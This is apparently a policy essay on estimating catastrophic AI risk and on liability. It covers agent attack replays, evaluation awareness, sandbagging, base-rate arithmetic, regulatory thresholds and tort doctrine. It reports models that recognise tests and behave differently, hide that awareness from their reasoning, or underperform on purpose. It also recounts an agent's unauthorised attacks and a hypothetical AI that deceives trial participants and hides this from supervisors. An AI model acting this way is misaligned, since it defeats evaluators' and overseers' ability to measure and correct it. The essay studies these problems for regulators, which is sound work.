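Replaying a scenario is also a much easier way to measure risk than waiting for incidents. If a model attacks in 21% of replays, a change that halves the rate will produce a gap of two standard errors after about 100 replays of each version. A regulator could use replays to check whether a developer's repair works, or to measure how much a missing safeguard contributed to an incident. Running replays with and without the safeguard provides a comparison like the natural experiment in *Griggs*, but under conditions the researcher controls.

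AISI's result doesn't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Suppose people give agents 100 million tasks a year, and an agent in the situation AISI tested attacks 21% of the time. There would be about 21,000 attacks a year if one task in 1,000 created a similar situation, but about 21 if only one in a million did.

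### Models that recognise tests

All these experiments rely on models behaving in tests much as they would elsewhere. That assumption has become harder to defend as models have got better at recognising tests. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but were more likely to say that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

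AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose a regulator runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, the rate of such behaviour in scenarios of this kind is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour in that condition is about 7%. Those 40 scenarios may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

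The problem is worse when the test does find some bad behaviour. Mythos 5.2 took unauthorised actions in 3.1% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. If it had also suspected a test in 96% of all the scenarios, its rate of unauthorised actions in the other 4% could have been anywhere from 0% to 78%. The high end would require that it took no unauthorised actions whenever it suspected a test, which is unlikely but can't be ruled out from the overall rate alone.

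The 96% figure covers cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, which is different from being sure of it, and a well-behaved model would act the same way in either case. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so almost as often when working for a customer, its behaviour in tests may be representative. The results are dangerous to rely on if the model can tell tests from ordinary use and acts differently in each.

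There is evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model's covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed its awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Tests would make such a model look safer than it is.

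But suspicion could also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks everyone around it is fictional may attack people it would otherwise leave alone, and its test results would then exaggerate the danger. Mythos 5's reasoning suggested this effect, although the replays provide little evidence that its belief caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because real people received some of Mythos 5's messages.

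A regulator therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested just by adding a safety margin. cheema (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its automated tests and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

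How often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show whether it can recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish tests from real use when researchers asked them to. A review post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that a Mythos model acted on its awareness of a test without leaving any trace of that awareness in its written reasoning.

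Models can also hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is called sandbagging (O'Brien, *Evaluation Awareness*). A model that sandbagged during an uplift trial would give participants worse help than it would give a real attacker, so the trial would underestimate the added risk. Sandbagging is harder over weeks of conversation with many people than on a short exam, so uplift trials are probably less exposed to it than automated tests.

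The most direct remedy is to change the model's awareness of being tested and measure the result. Researchers with access to a model's internals can weaken the signals associated with being tested, rerun the same scenario and compare the rates of bad behaviour, much as AISI changed what it told Mythos 5. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, because without it governments may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. The method is imperfect because weakening one signal can affect others, and a model with altered internals isn't quite the model that people use.

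### Inputs that experiments can't supply

Better experiments would remove only part of the uncertainty. Suppose experts agree that people try to cause some kind of catastrophe between 1 and 100 times a year, and that AI raises each attempt's chance of success by between 0.02 and 2 percentage points. AI would then add between 0.0002 and 2 catastrophes a year, a range of 10,000 to 1. If an ideal trial showed that the increase was exactly 0.2 points, the estimate would still run from 0.002 to 0.2 catastrophes a year, a range of 100 to 1, because the number of attempts would still be uncertain.

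Experiments face a form of the base-rate problem. An experiment can narrow the estimated chance of harm under particular conditions, but the rate of harm in the world also depends on how often those conditions occur. Analysts have to get that frequency from another source.

Comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates because some of the unknown numbers cancel. Suppose attackers succeed 0.1% of the time without AI, 0.3% with a model and 0.15% with the same model after its developer adds a safeguard. The safeguard removes three-quarters of the added risk, whether there is one attempt a year or a hundred. This works only if the safeguard doesn't change the number of attempts and attackers can't switch to a model without it. A court could use the result to decide whether the developer had turned down a safer alternative, but not to estimate how many deaths to expect from the original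 model.

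## Comparing the evidence and setting a threshold for action

The three substitutes for outcome statistics have different weaknesses, so they suit different decisions.

| | Precursor indicators | Near-miss data | Counterfactual estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | A condition, such as a dangerous capability or a broken safeguard | An event that went part of the way to a catastrophe | The barriers that failed in a real event, or the results of a trial or replay |
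| Assumed | The condition makes a catastrophe more likely | A similar event could go further next time | How often the remaining barriers fail, or how often the tested conditions occur |
| Base-rate problem | Nobody knows what share of flagged systems are dangerous | Nobody knows how many near misses there are for each catastrophe | Nobody has a full count of attempts, or a record of how often the last barriers fail |
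| How a developer could distort it | Test weakly, or train the model on the test | Search less, or report less | Choose favourable scenarios and assumptions |
| Decisions it can support | More testing, extra safeguards | Investigations, repairs | Choosing between safeguards, ranking incidents by urgency |

A regulator can sometimes act on weak evidence, if acting costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

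### False alarms

Suppose one AI system in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe while in service. A precursor indicator flags 90% of those systems and 5% of the rest. Nobody can yet measure such rates for AI, but an indicator this good would be impressive. Among 100,000 systems, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would cause a catastrophe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
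| Would not | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged systems are dangerous, so a flagged system has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. A regulator overseeing 20 new systems a year would see about one flag a year and wait an average of 55 years for a correct one.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an indicator. This one classifies 95% of systems correctly, while a rule that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. As *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) explains, accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless cases when an event is very rare.

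American courts have a similar problem with the tools that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, studied flags for violent crime. The strength of a flag is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. If *π* is the base rate, a flag is correct at least a share *α* of the time only if

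likelihood ratio ≥ *α*/(1 − *α*) × (1 − *π*)/*π*

Police arrest about 2–5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and the published evidence suggests that current tools achieve 2 to 6. The AI indicator's ratio is much higher, at 18 (90% divided by 5%), but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it would need a ratio of 999 to be right half the time.

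Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the same cases stay at the top. Pollanen also shows how closer surveillance can make flags less reliable. In one illustration, two groups offend equally often, but the authorities record more risk factors among the harmless members of one group. A flag is right 64% of the time in the less closely watched group and 11% in the other. Flags could likewise be less reliable for an AI developer that monitors its systems unusually closely.

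### When acting on a flag pays

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of it. If a system has a probability *p* of causing the catastrophe, the safeguard prevents an average of *p* × $500 billion in harm. It is worth its cost if *p* is above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. In general, a safeguard that costs *c* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L* pays if

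*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

| Base rate | System | Chance of catastrophe | Average harm prevented | Worth $1 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | Flagged | 1.8% | $8.9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | Not flagged | 0.011% | $53 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | Flagged | 0.018% | $90 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | Not flagged | 0.0001% | $0.5 million | No |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, acting on a flag is worth the cost even though nearly all flags are false alarms. Adding the safeguard to all 5,085 flagged systems would cost about $5 trillion and prevent 45 catastrophes, worth $45 trillion. Adding it to the unflagged systems would cost $95 trillion and prevent only five catastrophes, worth $5 trillion.

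If the risk before the flag is 1 in 100,000, acting on the flag is no longer worthwhile. The indicator is as good as before, but the starting risk is much lower.

Satellite operators face a similar trade-off. They can move a satellite to avoid a possible collision, but frequent manoeuvres disrupt its mission and shorten its life. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) argues that because collisions are so unlikely, limiting false alarms is often the more important concern. For AI, limiting false alarms would matter more if the safeguard were expensive or the possible harm were modest.

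### Adding a near miss or a trial result

Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for updating an estimate:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a system is dangerous start at 1 to 999. The flag multiplies them by 18, giving 18 to 999, or 1.8%.

Now suppose one of the flagged system's agents breaks into another company's network, and someone stops it before it does any damage. If 20% of dangerous systems and 2% of harmless ones have a near miss like this, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds rise to 180 to 999, a probability of about 15%.

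A reassuring result from a weak test only slightly lowers the estimated probability that a system is dangerous. Suppose a small uplift trial would find no effect for 95% of harmless systems, but also for 70% of dangerous ones. Finding no effect would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.74 (70/95). It would lower the flagged system's probability from 1.8% to 1.3%, and the safeguard would still be worth buying.

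Forecasters made a real update of this kind after the 2025 laboratory trial in which language models did not significantly help novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the result was public, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the three main tasks, but 5% did. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them.

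That is a small change for such a surprising result, which suggests that the forecasters thought the risk depended heavily on things the trial had not measured. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

Experts expect capability indicators to have a somewhat larger effect. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several specified capabilities. This increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 5. In the AI example, the same ratio would raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.5%, still enough to justify the safeguard.

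### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by 18 and then by 10 is correct only if flagged systems are as likely to have a near miss as unflagged systems that are equally dangerous. Suppose the indicator measures how often a model leaves its sandbox in tests. Harmless systems that it flags are probably more likely to have near misses than other harmless systems. If 10% of them have one, instead of 2%, a near miss has a likelihood ratio of only 2 for flagged systems. The chance that a flagged system with a near miss is dangerous is then 3.5%, not 15%.

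This difference could change the decision. Suppose withdrawing the system would cost $50 billion and remove the risk entirely. That is $49 billion more than the safeguard, which removes half the risk, so withdrawal is better only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 10%. A regulator that counted the same weakness twice would withdraw a system when it should have added the safeguard.

If a second piece of evidence only repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change. Half of the AI incidents on METR's list came from Anthropic's safety reports, so a regulator who has already read those reports should not treat the list as separate confirmation of those incidents.

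Double counting can also make a risk look too small. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have independent evidence, and the analyst starts from even odds, the combined estimate is 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's estimate because each has given the analyst a separate reason to doubt that a catastrophe will happen. But if both experts read the same articles, the analyst should settle on a figure between theirs, about 17%.

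Real evidence about AI is likely to overlap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a single evaluation can bear on several doubts about a system. Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with two separate arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare this to running several versions of a program so that one can work where another fails. The comparison also suggests that both arguments could fail together, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

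### How much the starting estimate matters

Experts disagree widely about the starting estimate. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups, with 11 members each, still disagreed widely after eight weeks of reading and debating, finishing at 0.12% and 20%. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

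These forecasts concern the whole world, so a regulator can't use them directly as the risk from one system. But suppose experts disagreed just as widely about one system. With the same indicator and safeguard, their starting estimates would lead to these decisions:

| Starting estimate | If flagged | If not flagged | Which systems should get the safeguard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005% | 0.09% | 0.0005% | None |
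| 0.3% | 5.1% | 0.03% | Flagged ones |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% | Flagged ones |
| 25% | 86% | 3.4% | All |

If the estimated probability is below about 1 in 9,000, the safeguard is not worth buying even for a flagged system, and if it is above about 1 in 54, the safeguard is worth buying for every system. Between those thresholds, the regulator should decide by whether a system is flagged, so experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold may still agree about what to do.

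Whether the safeguard is worth its cost also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. If 1,000 leading systems share that risk equally, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an event. But for a $100 billion loss, the safeguard would prevent about $0.9 billion of harm per flagged system, slightly less than it costs.

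The same experts gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and a 5% chance if it progressed rapidly. Dividing the 1% evenly among 1,000 systems gives each system about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. At that probability, acting on a flag would be worth the expense if the catastrophe cost more than $11 trillion, as one that killed over a tenth of humanity surely would.

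A regulator that can't choose between two starting estimates can average them. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 seem equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.05%. A flag raises it to 0.9%, which makes the safeguard worth its cost. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the question of what would happen if a regulator greatly overestimated a catastrophe's probability. In this example, acting wastes about $0.9 billion per flagged system if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, while failing to act loses about $7.9 billion if it is 1 in 1,000.

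Averaging gives a lot of influence to the most worried experts. If 99 experts said the risk was zero and one said 25%, the average would be 0.25%, and the regulator would act on every flag. The regulator should therefore ask what evidence supports the high estimates before averaging.

### Matching the evidence to the consequence

The regulator could instead investigate first, which costs less than the safeguard. Suppose an investigation costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous system, which then gets the safeguard. If the regulator would otherwise do nothing, investigating is worth the cost whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 25,000. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a flagged system has a 1 in 5,600 chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should investigate it even though buying the safeguard straight away would not be worth the cost.

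Large penalties need much stronger evidence because they hold a particular company responsible, and a false alarm punishes a company whose system was harmless. If a regulator fined every developer whose system was flagged, it would fine about 55 developers of harmless systems for each developer of a dangerous one. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and some serious cases require "clear and convincing" evidence. Pollanen cites a survey of federal judges who put that higher standard at a probability of about 75% on average.

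| Response | Chance of danger needed | Likelihood ratio needed at 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio needed at 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million investigation | 0.004% | None | 4 |
| $1 billion safeguard | 0.2% | 2 | 200 |
| $50 billion withdrawal | About 10% | 110 | 11,000 |
| Penalty, if danger must be more likely than not | 50% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Penalty, if the evidence must be clear and convincing | 75% | 3,000 | 300,000 |

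The indicator's ratio of 18 can justify an investigation at either base rate, but the safeguard only at the higher one. It can't justify a withdrawal or a penalty by itself. Adding a fully independent near miss would bring the combined ratio to 180, which would support withdrawal only at the higher base rate and would still be far too weak for a penalty. To impose a fine for the near miss itself, however, the regulator would have to prove only that the event happened.

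A temporary ban is easier to justify than a permanent one. If pausing a release for a month costs $1 billion and gives investigators time to halve the risk, the threshold is 0.2%, the same as for the safeguard.

Nuclear regulators already match their response to the evidence. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, inspectors' findings are rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing safety significance. One yellow result, or three white ones at the same time, marks an area of safety as degraded. As a plant's results get worse, the NRC moves from routine to extra inspections, then to meetings with senior managers and, if performance becomes unacceptable, an order to shut down.

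The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) explains that crossing a threshold should mean much the same thing whether the evidence comes from an indicator or an inspection. This consistency makes the regulator's response predictable and leaves a plant's owner less room to bargain over it. An AI regulator could copy the gradual response, but it would have to set the thresholds with far less operating experience. It would also have to check that three mild warnings came from three different problems.

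### The objection about false precision

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on such probabilities, call them speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The flagged system's 1.8% could mislead people because it looks like a measurement but depends on guesses about the base rate and the indicator's accuracy. The figure would be 15% if the indicator flagged 0.5% of harmless systems instead of 5%, and 0.45% if it flagged 20%.

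Yet all three figures are above 0.2%, so the decision would be the same. The calculation is more useful for finding which guesses affect the decision than for estimating the risk. Its inputs don't need to be precise, and the order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would often be enough, since the flag determines the decision at any value between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 54.

A second reply is that a regulator can't avoid making an estimate. If it declines to require a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it is acting as though the risk is below 0.2%. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander likewise argued that unreliable forecasts can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

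This reply is mostly right, though a regulator might also refuse because it lacks legal authority or doubts that the safeguard works. Keeping the estimate implicit also hides a choice about how much risk people should have to accept. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The paper calls for a public process to set them, as happened for aircraft and medicines, so that engineers and companies don't make the choice alone.

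Lohn would keep the numbers but separate ignorance from chance. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side in six is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is one in six. Only the two blank sides are known not to have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

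By this method, the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could agree about the evidence for a catastrophe, both with a Belief of 0.05%. They would disagree about the evidence against it, so Plausibility would be about 50% for the sceptics and almost 100% for the concerned group. With either pair of numbers, the 0.2% threshold would fall between Belief and Plausibility, and the evidence wouldn't settle whether to buy the safeguard. But the gap would give the regulator a good reason to pay for an investigation that could narrow it.

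## Imposing liability before a catastrophe

American courts usually award damages only to people who have already suffered harm. A developer could expose millions of people to a small chance of disaster and owe them nothing if the disaster never happened.

### Why risk alone seldom supports a lawsuit

A railway negligently exposed its pipe fitter Michael Buckley to asbestos dust for three years. He had no symptoms but sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. The Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. Adar and Perry (2022) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that American negligence law makes harm part of the wrong, so no one has a claim if the carelessness caused no injury.

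Federal courts add a second requirement, called standing. Under Article III of the Constitution, they can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm. The leading decision on risk is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of one of these alerts.

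Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them but had not sent out the other 6,332 files. A jury awarded damages to all 8,185. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 could recover damages for the company's careless checking.

The others argued that the alerts had put them at risk. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion compares them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if the driver hits her, but not if she gets home safely. On this reasoning, Hugging Face could probably sue OpenAI for the cost of cleaning up after the July attack, but the patients of a hospital that the agents might have attacked instead could not.

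*TransUnion* binds only federal courts, and the law firm BCLP's analysis, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, suggests that suits without an injury might move to state courts. The decision also concerns private plaintiffs and leaves the executive branch to enforce general compliance with the law, so a regulator can seek a penalty without finding an injured person if a statute allows it.

### Where the law already acts on risk

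A federal court can order a defendant to stop creating a risk that is imminent and substantial. A 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will cause a catastrophe while it is in use may be neither imminent nor substantial. The plaintiff also needs a law that entitles them to the order. According to Adar and Perry, negligence law would not have entitled Buckley to such an order even while the exposure was ongoing.

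Some courts make defendants pay for medical monitoring. In 1987 New Jersey's supreme court allowed such a claim by residents whose drinking water a town landfill had polluted, and California's allowed monitoring claims in 1993. A similar claim might cover the cost of inspecting a water plant's computers after an AI agent broke into them. But the damages would depend on the price of the inspection, not on how many people the agent could have poisoned.

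Courts sometimes award damages in medical cases for a reduced chance of recovery. If a doctor's negligence cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 25%, and full damages would be $1 million, the patient or the family can receive $150,000. The patient has usually already died or become worse, and the uncertainty is about whether the doctor caused it.

Criminal law can punish people for creating danger even when no one is hurt. Many states punish drunk driving and reckless endangerment, which means knowingly creating a serious danger of death or injury. However, neither offence is effects-based accountability, because the ban on drunk driving is a conduct rule and reckless endangerment depends on the offender's state of mind.

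### Is being put at risk a harm?

If exposure to a risk is itself a harm, a dangerous model has already harmed everyone it endangers, and effects-based accountability can apply before a catastrophe. In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that such exposure is a harm. Finkelstein and the main critics of this view both use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one makes them worse off even if the feared outcome never happens.

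In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a lottery machine that holds 20 balls and fires a gun at a man called Adam, who knows nothing about it, if ball 13 comes out. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before the machine starts or after a ball has come out. But suppose a perfect predictor can see that ball 13 will not come out. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk itself does not harm Adam, although being shot would, and that the person who set up the machine still wrongs him.

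Rowe also rejects two other ways of treating risk as harm. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk takes away safe options, much as a trap takes away a safe path. Rowe replies that a trap can take away options, but a probability that exists only in the risk-taker's mind cannot. Placani argues that endangering people offends their dignity. Rowe answers that shooting at someone with a gun secretly loaded with a blank is just as offensive, although there is no real chance of injury.

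Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, responds by defining probability as what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning every available fact. If perfect prediction is possible and ball 13 will not come out, the probability that it will is zero, so Adam faces no risk and the example proves nothing. If perfect prediction is impossible, the risk is a fact about the world, like the temperature, and it can set back Adam's interest in safety without his noticing.

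This defence has the awkward consequence that, if perfect prediction were possible, every danger that didn't materialise would have had a probability of zero, so no near miss would have harmed anyone through risk alone. A court also can't consult an ideal reasoner.

The view that risk can itself be a harm seems to be in the minority. Zhou argues in *Undesirably risky affairs* that unwanted risks can harm people, but acknowledges that most writers disagree. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that if liability requires harm, imposing a purely statistical risk should be neither a tort (a civil wrong) nor a crime.

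Adar and Perry would avoid the dispute by dropping the harm requirement. They think the law already treats careless driving as wrong before any crash, because the driver has breached the duty of care. They would let endangered people obtain injunctions, token damages, the money the defendant saved by skipping precautions and, for outrageous conduct, punitive damages. They are wary of making defendants compensate everyone at risk for the expected harm, partly because a risk to millions could produce millions of claims. Liability would still require an unreasonable risk, so it would depend on the defendant's conduct as well as the danger.

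### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would still require an injury, but would let courts hold a developer liable for a much larger risk when the injury itself was small. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that no court could collect full damages for a catastrophe, because the damages might bankrupt the developer or there might be no working courts left. A company therefore has little financial reason to care whether its model might do $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion.

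Weil calls such dangers uninsurable risks. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan asked where they begin, and Weil answered that current insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. The academic paper assumes a threshold of $1 trillion, but Weil said in the interview that courts should start with a low figure and raise it for companies that can show they have more insurance.

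Since courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, Weil wants them to award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness for these awards. He would also have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

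In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

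- Compensation is 100 × $100,000, or $10 million.
- The expected cost of the catastrophe is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- Dividing the $2 billion among the participants gives each $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to the $100,000.

The participants would prove their own injuries in the ordinary way, and the probability of a catastrophe would affect only the size of the award. This avoids the difficulty of showing that a system is more likely than not to be dangerous.

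Some injuries say more about catastrophic risk than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, $2 billion in the example. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm of the kind that the developer could pay for. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all the payable harms.

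Suppose the same system also makes arithmetic errors that injure another 100 people, causing a further $10 million of harm. If *E*ₚ is 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the second group, the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant then gets about $16.7 million in punitive damages and each victim of an arithmetic error gets about $3.3 million, again totaling $2 billion.

### When few deployments lead to a lawsuit

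The $2 billion award matches the risk only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If ten developers each deploy such a system and only one is successfully sued, they together create $20 billion of expected harm but pay only $2 billion. For the expected payment to match the risk, the award must be ten times as large.

| Share of deployments that lead to a lawsuit | Total punitive award needed | Award per participant | Ratio to compensation |
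| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 to 1 |
| 1 in 2 | $4 billion | $40 million | 400 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $2 billion | 20,000 to 1 |

Weil's formula makes this correction if *C*ₜ is the harm that the developer should have expected. With a 1-in-10 chance of $10 million of harm, *C*ₜ is $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is then a tenth of the total, and a tenth of $2 billion is $200 million. But Weil later describes estimating *C*ₜ as finding out how much harm the system has actually done. That harm is $10 million, which brings the award back to $20 million. A statute based on the formula would have to define *C*ₜ as expected harm.

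The nuclear precursor method would give the larger figure through a different calculation. If every path to the catastrophe begins with an event like the corrupted trial, and such events follow one deployment in ten, the chance of catastrophe given the event is 2%. Multiplying 2% by $1 trillion gives $20 billion. If only half the risk came from paths that begin with such an event, liability under this method would cover only that half.

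An award of $20 billion is also twice the size of the largest insurance policies Weil mentions, so liability for the small harm is partly uninsurable too. If a developer can pay only $10 billion and has a 1-in-10 chance of having to pay it, its expected payment is $1 billion, half the $2 billion it should be.

### The limits on punitive damages

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that constitutional due process limits punitive damages, and that one test is their ratio to the plaintiff's harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that awards are more likely to be lawful if the ratio is in single digits. The Court had allowed a much higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993).

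| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Approximate ratio | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TXO* | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| Weil's example | $10 million | $2 billion | 200 to 1 | |
| The same, with lawsuits after 1 deployment in 10 | $10 million | $20 billion | 2,000 to 1 | |

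At a ratio of 9 to 1, the trial participants could receive $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $2 billion. Lower courts often allow much less than that. In *TransUnion*, the court of appeals cut the punitive damages from about 6.5 times the other damages to four times.

Weil acknowledges that courts dislike high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages but notes that some precedents support them. *TXO* is the most useful because the Court considered both the harm the defendant's scheme caused and the harm it could have caused. If a court counted the $2 billion of expected harm, the ratio in Weil's example would be about 1 to 1.

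But the potential victim in *TXO* was the plaintiff, whereas nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people other than the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. A regulator might value a trial participant's life at $10 million. Even if the catastrophe were certain to kill that participant, a 0.2% risk of it would be an expected loss of $20,000 for them, which is one-thousandth of the proposed award.

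Legislatures can abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't override due process. They could instead have the state collect the money as a civil penalty, which would avoid giving each participant a $20 million windfall. Weil already suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund. But the Constitution also bans excessive fines, so a penalty based on unrealised harm would face a challenge under that ban.

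### Would the threat change what developers do?

The proposal fails if no smaller harm comes before the catastrophe, as Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability*. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give nobody an earlier reason to sue. Weil sees no strong reason to think such cases are likely. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, since agents escaped their limits several times before any catastrophe. But most of these escapes did little harm that a court could compensate, so some near misses may leave nobody with grounds to sue.

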